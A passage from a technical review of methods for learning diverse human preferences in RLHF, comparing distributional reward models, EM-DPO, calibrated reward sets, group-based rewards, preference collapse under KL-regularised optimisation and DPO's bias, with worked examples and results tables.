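$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\overline{\sigma^2}}.$$

A lower r² means that hidden context matters more. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combination. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but they gave such different values for the same data that r² is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

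The second test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. The risk-averse rows in the table use the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution.

| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
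|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses to these prompts tend to do well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so they get wide score distributions with low 1st percentiles. Without the risk-averse rule, DPL did worse than the ordinary model. The experiment tested only how the reward models ranked existing responses and did not involve training a chatbot on the new scores.

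### Which features of the spread do the data determine?

As in the correlated probit model, a win rate determines only the ratio of the gap between two means to the combined spread, and the shift and scale of the scores are arbitrary. This leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n responses, so three responses have four unknowns but only three win rates. With five or more responses, there are more win rates than unknowns, but if all the means are equal, every comparison is a tie whatever the spreads are.

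Another problem is that DPL draws each response's score independently, although one person's scores for different responses are usually related. In the 70/30 example, the 70% group scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the 30% group scores them at 0, 2 and 4. A and C are equally divisive, and everyone gives B the same score. People who like A dislike C, so the gap between A and C varies more than it would if the scores were independent. To reproduce the three win rates exactly, mean-and-variance DPL has to make A's standard deviation at least about 2.7 times C's, or C's at least about 2.7 times A's. Both solutions fit equally well, so a developer using DPL to find the most divisive response could get either A or C.

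The means aren't reliable either because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, pooled comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average utility.

For the reversed-pair population, mean-and-variance DPL would return three equal means and arbitrary spreads. Categorical DPL would give every response all ten scores with equal probability, because Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small bonus for evenly spread probabilities to stabilise training. It would return the same result for a population that chose at random. Even the correct spreads would not be enough to recover the rankings. If A and C each score 4 or 0 with equal probability and B always scores 2, drawing each response's score independently puts B first a quarter of the time, although nobody in the population ranks B first.

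Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL estimates the distribution of utilities accurately. DPL is fitted by maximum likelihood to anonymous comparisons, so Shirali and colleagues' result on M-estimators implies that it can't accurately recover that distribution in general.

### A separate model for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues assume the population consists of K types, and they use a record of which person made each choice. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one language model per type. It combines direct preference optimisation with expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit a mixture when nobody knows who belongs to which group.

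The method starts with a guess at the K models and the share $\eta_k$ of each type. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that person i belongs to type k:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is person i's j-th choice, and $P_k$ is the probability of that choice under model k's implied scores. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and the first type chooses A over B with probability 88% and the second with probability 12%. Someone who chooses A once belongs to the first type with probability 88%. A second such choice, on a different prompt, raises that probability to 98%.

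In the maximisation step, the new share of each type is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over people. Each model is then retrained on everyone's choices, with person i's choices weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$ for model k. Chidambaram and colleagues repeat the two steps five times in their experiments. They choose K by testing on validation data and warn that the result is sensitive to the starting values.

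Knowing who made each choice helps the method only if people make several choices. With one choice per person, the product has a single factor and the likelihood depends only on how often people make each choice, just as it does for anonymous data.

This was the case in the personality experiment described earlier, where the first two of the three simulated personalities had exactly opposite tastes. The table compares EM-DPO with clustering users by the text of the phrases they chose, training one model for everybody, and training on the users' true types.

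| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Text clusters, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Text clusters, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

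EM-DPO predicted the opposed personalities 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points more accurately with three-way choices than with two-way choices. This is consistent with the theorem that three-way choices identify the distribution of tastes when two-way choices don't. However, a three-way choice also gives more information, since the chosen phrase beats two others. That could explain part of the gain, and accuracy with text clusters rose too. The paper reports no margins of error.

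Accuracy for the third personality fell by 1.7 points, although the average margin between the implied scores of chosen and rejected phrases rose from 0.585 to 0.729. The single model predicted this personality better than any other method that wasn't given the true types. The other personalities' opposite tastes cancel when the pairs are pooled, which leaves only the third personality's taste for a single model to learn.

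A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls from many countries. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each of whom answered 32 questions. The simulated people chose answers at the frequencies found in their country's poll, and a random other answer was used as the rejected one. This produced 48,000 linked comparisons.

| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
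|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Text clusters | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| True countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than the single model for Britain, the smallest group, by 2.9 points and for Pakistan by 1.3, but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy over the four countries was 73.5%, against 73.0% for the single model and 74.0% for models trained with the true countries. Because these averages are so close, accuracy is a weak test of whether the method found the groups. EM-DPO's score margins were clearly larger than the single model's in all four countries.

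On the reversed-pair population, the result would depend on whether the data link each person's answers. With one pairwise choice per person, two models that start identical stay identical, because both receive evenly divided labels, while two that start with exactly opposite rewards keep them, however large those rewards are. Both outcomes reproduce the ties perfectly. If the data link each person's choice between A and B to their choice between B and C, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, so two types with the correct rankings fit best.

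If everyone chose a favourite among A, B and C, half would choose A, half would choose C and none would choose B. Two types could produce this result, but so could a single type that likes A and C equally and dislikes B. To rule out the single type, the developer would also need ties in pairwise comparisons, or choices from other sets.

### Votes that match the win rates

Some methods give up on finding the true types. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a small set of reward functions whose combined votes match the observed win rates. Each function $r_m$ has a weight $\alpha_m$, the weights add up to 1, and a function votes for whichever response it scores higher. The predicted win rate of i over j is

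$$\hat w_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\alpha_m\,\mathbf 1[r_m(i)>r_m(j)].$$

The set of rewards is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between predicted and true win rates is at most ε. Training requires only the share of labellers who preferred each response in a pair, not the labellers' identities or groups.

A small set of reward functions is enough for approximate calibration. If we pick k people at random from the population and give each person's reward function equal weight, the expected squared error for a pair with win rate w is w(1 − w)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are thus enough for a squared error of ε = 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of size proportional to 1/ε always exists.

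This proof doesn't help a developer find the set, because nobody observes people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set even from the exact win rates for a single prompt. Instead, they approximate the set one function at a time. They fit the first reward function to the vote shares, calculate the remaining errors, fit the next function to those errors, and readjust all the weights. They repeat this until they have the desired number of functions.

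The experiments used Llama 3 8B and up to eight reward functions per dataset. Three datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, contained human labels. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the labels came from ten reward models. On held-out prompts, two to four functions together had a lower calibration error than the best possible single function, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

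However, this benchmark is weak because the single function has to assign 100% to one response. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, its squared error is therefore at least 0.37², or about 0.14. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict 63% for the same pair and have no error. The result shows that several functions represent disagreement better than one all-or-nothing function, but it doesn't show that they predict win rates better than an ordinary reward model does.

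Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the functions in each set differ. Each function ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed substantially, though least for the Reddit summaries. So the functions are not near-copies, but they could differ without matching the views of any group of people.

Matching win rates can't settle which views people hold, since many populations share the same win rates. Halpern and colleagues say so explicitly and aim for any calibrated set. For the reversed-pair population, any ranking and its reverse, each with half the weight, are perfectly calibrated:

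| Calibrated set | First choices (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

Only the first of these is the real population, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. With all three pairs tied, the first reward function learns nearly equal scores, so small accidental differences decide its ranking. Suppose that ranking is B, A, C. If the data list each pair in both orders, the second function then learns the reverse ranking from the first function's errors. Half the weight would go to a reward function that ranks C, the paragraph, highest, although nobody in the population does.

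A set of reward functions that is only approximately calibrated can leave out even more views. If 5% of people disagree with everybody else about every pair, leaving them out changes each win rate by at most five points, so the squared error is at most 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues consider it an advantage to remove extreme views, and they prove that a calibrated set can omit them with a limited increase in calibration error. For a developer who wants to know how large a minority is, a small calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the set represents that minority.

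Pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee the right share of people picking each response as their favourite when there are three or more to choose from. Fixing this would require richer data, such as rankings.

### One reward for each known group

If the developer knows each labeller's group, the simplest approach is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) follows this approach and then trains one policy for everybody. The objective is based on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the utility of whoever is worst off:

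$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward for group u, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

A small group's rewards are learned from few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examined how much this matters by repeating a test on film reviews in which a simulated majority wanted positive reviews and a simulated minority wanted short ones. The minority's average score fell as its share of the data shrank. The method treated the two groups similarly only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

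Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, tries to learn from the majority what the groups have in common. If φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the response, group u's reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot Bw_u.$$

The matrix B has K columns, each describing a trait that people may value. The vector $w_u$ contains group u's weights on the traits, which add up to 1. Training jointly fits B to everyone's comparisons and $w_u$ to group u's comparisons. The policy then maximises the reward of the worst-off group, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, but with a penalty for uncertainty.

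Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. In the film reviews, the majority now wanted short text, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a 20% weight, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step questioning. Formulas and small models simulated both groups and produced all the labels in these two tasks. The table gives the minority's average score in each.

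| Minority's share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on the reviews and about 0.415 on the mathematics. Sharing traits helped the minority at every size tested in the reviews, but in the mathematics it helped only when the minority's share was 10% or less. At 15% and 20%, separate rewards did better. The mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gaps.

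The theory offers less support than it appears to. Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound in which every group's estimation error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But if K, the number of traits, is at least the number of groups, each group can have its own column of B. The majority's comparisons then contain no information about the minority's column, so the reward of a minority that made only one comparison can't be estimated accurately. The review and mathematics experiments each had two groups, with K of 2 and 16, so the model didn't force the groups to share anything. Any benefit had to come from the training process. The model forces groups to share only when there are fewer traits than groups, and even then, only the minority's comparisons can reveal a trait that nobody else cares about.

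Both methods also compare reward levels between groups, but pairwise comparisons don't determine these levels. Suppose half of the reversed-pair population scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 2 and 4. Without the penalty, always writing B is one of the best policies, and it gives both groups 2. Adding an arbitrary constant, such as 1, to all of the second group's scores changes none of its choices, but always writing B then gives the groups 2 and 3. The policy can now raise the minimum to 2.5 by writing A, the shorter answer, instead of B a quarter of the time.

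Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem when they merge the models from EM-DPO into one policy by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the gap between its average reward under its own best policy and under the shared one, so a constant added to all its rewards cancels out. In their tests, the largest regret was 1.73 on the opinion polls, compared with 3.18 for ordinary direct preference optimisation, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14.

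Knowing each person's group would be enough to recover the reversed-pair population if the groups matched people's tastes. One group would always prefer the shorter answer and the other the longer, and the group sizes would give the share of people with each preference. But if the groups were age brackets, each evenly divided over length, every group would produce three ties, and the separate rewards would be as uninformative as a single reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

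Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a developer without group labels can infer them with the hard clustering algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF*, which assigns each person entirely to one group. With only one comparison per person, hard clustering can find groups that don't exist. Even if people choose at random, it can put everyone who chose the shorter answer in one group and everyone else in another, so the population appears to contain two groups with opposite preferences.

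### Assumptions and tests

| Method | Data needed beyond pooled pairs | Main assumption | Result for the reversed-pair population | Labels in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | None | Scores of different responses are independent | Equal means, arbitrary or uniform spreads | Human, with half replaced by GPT-3.5's |
| EM-DPO | Linked answers or choices among three | A few types | Correct types with linked answers, otherwise dependent on the start | Simulated |
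| Pairwise calibration | Vote shares for each pair | A few reward functions are enough | Any ranking and its reverse | Human in three datasets, reward models in one |
| Separate group rewards | Each labeller's group | Members of a group share a reward | Correct if groups match tastes | Simulated |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each labeller's group | Groups also share traits | Correct if groups match tastes | Simulated |

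The two methods with human labels use pooled data, which can't determine the distribution in general. Other methods could recover it if they had linked answers or suitable groups, but their results above all come from simulated people whose types the researchers chose. Simulations help check an algorithm because the right answer is known, but they can't show whether real people fall into a few types or whether recorded groups match people's tastes.

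Testing this would require comparing the learned distribution with a measured one. Researchers could ask each person in one sample to rank the same full set of responses, and train the method on a few choices from each person in another sample. Tatli and colleagues made this kind of comparison for five shoes, with one answer per person in the second sample.

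## What does reinforcement learning do with the fitted reward?

Developers train a policy to raise a reward model's scores, and users see only the policy's answers. This training can magnify errors in the scores. It can also make the answers lopsided even when the scores are right.

### The optimal policy

Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y. The reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Standard training looks for the policy with the highest value of

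$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on it. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

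To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

The formula is easier to interpret as log-odds:

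$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}.$$

A strong penalty (large β) shrinks the score gap, so the policy stays close to the reference model. A weak penalty enlarges the gap, and as β approaches zero the policy produces only the highest-scoring response. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, but multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

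The formula describes the target of training. A real policy may not reach it, because developers often stop early and a network can't represent every distribution.

### The 60/40 population

If all pairs are sampled equally often, maximum likelihood gives scores of about 1.24 to A, 1.55 to B and 0 to C. The table shows the optimal policy for several penalties, assuming the reference model writes each answer equally often.

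| Penalty strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| True first-choice shares | 60% | 40% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, the policy almost always writes a paragraph, although 60% of people like the one-line answer best. Liu, Long and colleagues say the penalty is usually small in practice, and they study the limit where it goes to zero. For the 60/40 population, they conclude that a fully optimised policy always writes B, even though A is the Condorcet winner.

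The outcome also depends on how the developer samples pairs. If the compared responses come from a model that writes C a tenth as often as A or B, the fitted reward ranks A first. With that model as the reference, the policy writes A 57% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. The near-universal answer at β = 0.1 therefore changes from a paragraph to a single line.

Shirali and colleagues estimated how often such reversals could happen with real opinions. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, moving away from uniform sampling could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 (9% of all questions). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. They trained no policies on these questions, but a policy trained with a weak penalty would almost always give the top answer.

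### Errors from the fit and from optimisation

To separate the two sources of error, suppose the developer had scores equal to the logarithms of the true first-choice shares. A would then score log 1.5, or about 0.41, above B, and C's score would be minus infinity. The table gives the share of the policy's answers that are A, the majority's favourite.

| Scores | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From true first-choice shares | 60% | 98% |
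| From maximum likelihood | 38% | 5% |

With the weak penalty, reinforcement learning nearly eliminates the minority's favourite even when the scores are correct. When the reward is fitted by maximum likelihood, it nearly eliminates the larger group's favourite instead.

How much of the total error comes from the fit and how much from the penalty depends on which we change first. If we change the scores first, the fit lowers A's share by 22 percentage points and the penalty lowers it by another 33. If we change the penalty first, A's share rises by 38 points and the fit then lowers it by 94. Improving the fit without strengthening the penalty would therefore replace one lopsided policy with another.

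Whether a lopsided policy is a fault depends on how it is used. If each user receives one answer sampled from the policy, a policy that copies the true 60/40 split gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of users their favourite, while one that always writes A gives 60% of users theirs. Copying the split makes more sense when a developer wants varied answers, or when people use the model to estimate what others think.

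In the reversed-pair population, the three scores are equal, so the optimal policy is the reference model at any penalty β. But a finite sample rarely produces an exact tie. With 10,000 labels for each pair, sampling error typically leaves a gap of about 0.016 between two scores. This gap has little effect at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it would make the policy write one answer about five times as often as the other.

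### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They argue that this can happen even when the reward model is perfect. If 51% of people prefer response A and 49% prefer response B, maximising the reward without a penalty produces a policy that always gives A.

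A penalty prevents this extreme but doesn't generally make the policy match the reward model. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, a response with a 70% win rate takes more than 99% of the probability. With β = 1, the remaining distortion comes from the reference model. For two responses, the optimal policy gives A a share of

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A)+p_{\text{ref}}(B)\,p_{\text{reward}}(B)},$$

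where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a response's share of the pair's probability under the reference model and $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the win rate that the reward model predicts. Suppose the reference model writes A nine times as often as B, and the reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer B. The policy still writes A 86% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues show that other divergences from the same family (f-divergences) leave this dependence on the reference model in place.

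Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for the problem in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the reference model and calculated the relative probability that the model gave each one. These probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predictions were spread much more evenly. They aren't certain of the cause but suspect differences in length, because each additional token (a word or part of a word) multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1.

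If length is the cause, we can infer little about minority views from this evidence. A particular full-page answer is far less probable than a particular one-line answer, but there are vastly more possible full-page answers. A policy can therefore write long answers half the time while giving each one a negligible probability. Testing whether a policy neglects people who like long answers would require adding up the probabilities of all such answers.

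### A penalty that matches the reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues look for a different regulariser, meaning the term that training adds to the reward. They want a function R for which the best policy reproduces the reward model's own distribution over responses:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}.$$

The policy maximises the sum of π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] over all responses, with probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability must have the same effect on this sum. For some constant λ, therefore,

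$$r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=\lambda.$$

If the policy matches the reward model, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. R + πR′ is the derivative of πR, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant}.$$

Integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't affect which policy is best, because after averaging over responses they add the same amount for every policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. So preference matching adds the entropy to the average reward with a weight of exactly 1. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used entropy bonuses, but they tune the weight for performance.

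An entropy bonus with a weight of 1 has the same effect as the usual KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference model. The β = 1 row of the table for the 60/40 population therefore shows the preference-matching policy. This policy matches the reward model exactly, so it reproduces the reward model's errors and matches the population poorly.

A better-fitting reward model wouldn't necessarily help. The reward model fits the reversed-pair population perfectly, but the matching policy still writes each answer a third of the time, including the paragraph that nobody ranks first. The guarantee extends to people's first choices only if the population follows the Plackett–Luce model.

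### Experiments with preference matching

The pure version of preference matching failed on real text. Xiao, Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens in its own responses. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the standard penalty. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B repeated a single word hundreds of times.

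The likely reason is the number of possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if the reward model scored each gibberish text 50 points below a sensible answer, each would keep a relative weight of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², and together they would far outweigh the sensible answers.

A conditional version therefore applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is at least α, and the ordinary penalty elsewhere. In theory, this matches the reward model among responses that meet the threshold. The experiments set α to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most ten complete responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a long response almost never will. Xiao, Li and colleagues calculate probabilities token by token. If they also apply the threshold to tokens, their theorem about complete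 responses doesn't directly cover the experiments.

Both models were trained on a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with 112,000 training examples. The measure of success, preference matching divergence, compares the relative probabilities of two responses under the policy with the reward model's prediction. Zero means perfect agreement. The table uses the threshold with the lowest divergence in each setting.

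| Model | β | Divergence, standard | Divergence, matching | Entropy, standard | Entropy, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.84 | 1.57 |

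The reported improvement of 29% to 41% comes from two settings, Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. Across all six settings, the reduction ranges from 13% to 41%. The method also made responses longer. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

The choice of β changes the target as well as the training, because for values other than 1, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* divides the scores by β and treats the result as the reward. At β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 60% becomes 98%, and a policy that copied the 98% would have zero divergence. The paper defends the rescaling as a way to calibrate imperfect rewards, but a policy can then have a low divergence at β = 0.1 and still show the collapse that the method is meant to prevent.

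Preference matching produced lower entropy in every setting, including at the other thresholds, even though it adds a reward for entropy. Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on responses that the reference model already favours. None of the measurements compare the policy with people's preferences, so they can't show whether minority views became more common.

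### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because the policy formula expresses a score gap in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

$$r_A-r_B=\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

DPO inserts the right side into the Bradley–Terry formula and finds the policy that makes the observed choices most likely. If the policy can represent any distribution and data are unlimited, the implied score gaps match those of a separately fitted reward model. For the 60/40 population with equally sampled pairs and a uniform reference model, DPO therefore returns the policies in the earlier table, including the one that produces B 95% of the time.

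Shirali and colleagues show where DPO's derivation fails when people differ. They seek the policy that maximizes the average reward across types of people. The ratios of that policy's probabilities give the average score gap between two responses. But the win rate is the average of σ(gap) over types, while DPO treats it as σ of the average gap. The two are equal if everyone has the same gap, but generally not otherwise.

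In the 70/30 groups, the average scores of A, B and C are 2.8, 2 and 1.2. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the best policy for these averages would write A 61% of the time, B 27% and C 12%. DPO's policy writes A 50% of the time, B 31% and C 19%. It gets the order right but underestimates the gaps between the average scores, because each group's choice probabilities level off as its preferences become stronger.

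The order can also be wrong, as in the earlier example where 10% of people find response A offensive. With two responses, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy for the average reward writes response A about 0.2% of the time. DPO's policy writes it 92% of the time, because the weak penalty lets DPO amplify a win rate of only 56%.

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction based on how much the gaps vary between people. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and V its variance, then

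$$\text{win rate}\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Estimating V requires pairs of answers from the same person. In a synthetic test with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's preferred responses, although the average reward was highest near those of the outer two. The corrected version favoured the outer types' responses. However, its approximation can be poor when the types are unequal in size. In the 70/30 groups, A beats B 65% of the time. Given the true average reward gap, ordinary DPO's approximation gives 69% and the corrected version's gives 55%.

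A different loss, which uses only the pairs on which all types agree, recovers the best policy exactly if one person of every type labels each pair and all types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of everyone choosing A versus everyone choosing B are e raised to the sum of their score gaps, so unanimous labels are enough to estimate the average gap. Shirali and colleagues tested this loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred different lengths. DPO's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

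They built this dataset by drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels. If ten types are each evenly undecided about a pair, they all agree only once in 512 attempts on average. If they have firm and opposite preferences, as the two groups in the 60/40 population do about A and B, they never agree, and training with this loss gives no information about that pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard the disagreements. They suggest fitting a reward for each type and averaging the rewards instead.

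### Lost diversity in trained models

These calculations show that reward fitting and optimisation can suppress common preferences, but we can't tell from a lopsided model alone which stage of training made it lopsided. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that models often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion. Starting from a uniform reference model, a perfectly fitted 60/40 preference and a penalty of about 0.09 would produce that figure, but so would a reference model that was already that lopsided, with no contribution from the reward.

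More recent evidence leaves the same ambiguity. The 21 language models in the 2025 Community Alignment study rarely wrote answers with traditional values, but they had been through pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations and, in many cases, several kinds of reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could have narrowed their answers. The study's fine-tuning experiments worked much better with varied candidate responses, which suggests that a lack of variety in the comparisons is part of the cause.

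The experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B come closer to isolating the effect of optimisation, because each model keeps the same pretraining and fine-tuning while β changes. As β fell from 1 to 0.1 under the standard penalty, entropy dropped from 1.05 to 0.92 for Llama-2-7B and stayed almost the same for OPT-1.3B, at 1.84 and 1.85. But these policies stayed very close to their reference models, with divergences of at most 0.05, so they provide little evidence of what heavier optimisation would do. In addition, entropy measures variety in wording, which can stay high even when every answer expresses the same opinion.

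To measure the effect of the fit, researchers would need a population whose first choices had been recorded directly. They could train several policies from one reference model, using the same penalty but scores from different fits, and count how often each policy gives each kind of answer. Repeating this with a stronger penalty would measure the effect of optimisation, and counting the reference model's answers would show how much of the imbalance it already had.

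## Can alignment succeed without knowing the distribution?

A developer who only wants a good policy may not need to know how preferences divide. Several methods use the win rates alone, without estimating who holds which ranking. They avoid some errors of the Bradley–Terry fit, but they must treat the reversed-pair population and the uniform population alike, because both produce three ties. Whether that matters depends on how the developer defines a good policy.

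### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model. This network reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the win rate of one over the other. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats. Liu, Long and colleagues study the objective in the limit of a vanishing penalty:

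$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,w(y,y'),\qquad w(y,y)=\tfrac12.$$

Here w(y, y′) is the win rate of y over y′. One player chooses π, the opponent chooses π′, and the sum is the probability that a random person prefers the first player's response. Neither player has an advantage, so a policy that solves the problem wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

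In the 60/40 population, the game's solution is to always write A. A beats B and C by 60 to 40, so no opponent can win more than half the time against it. By contrast, reinforcement learning on the fitted Bradley–Terry scores would favour B if the developer sampled all pairs equally. Win rates don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, so the game's solution doesn't either, as long as every pair has enough labels.

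In practice, training penalises both players for moving away from the reference model. With penalty strength β, the equilibrium satisfies

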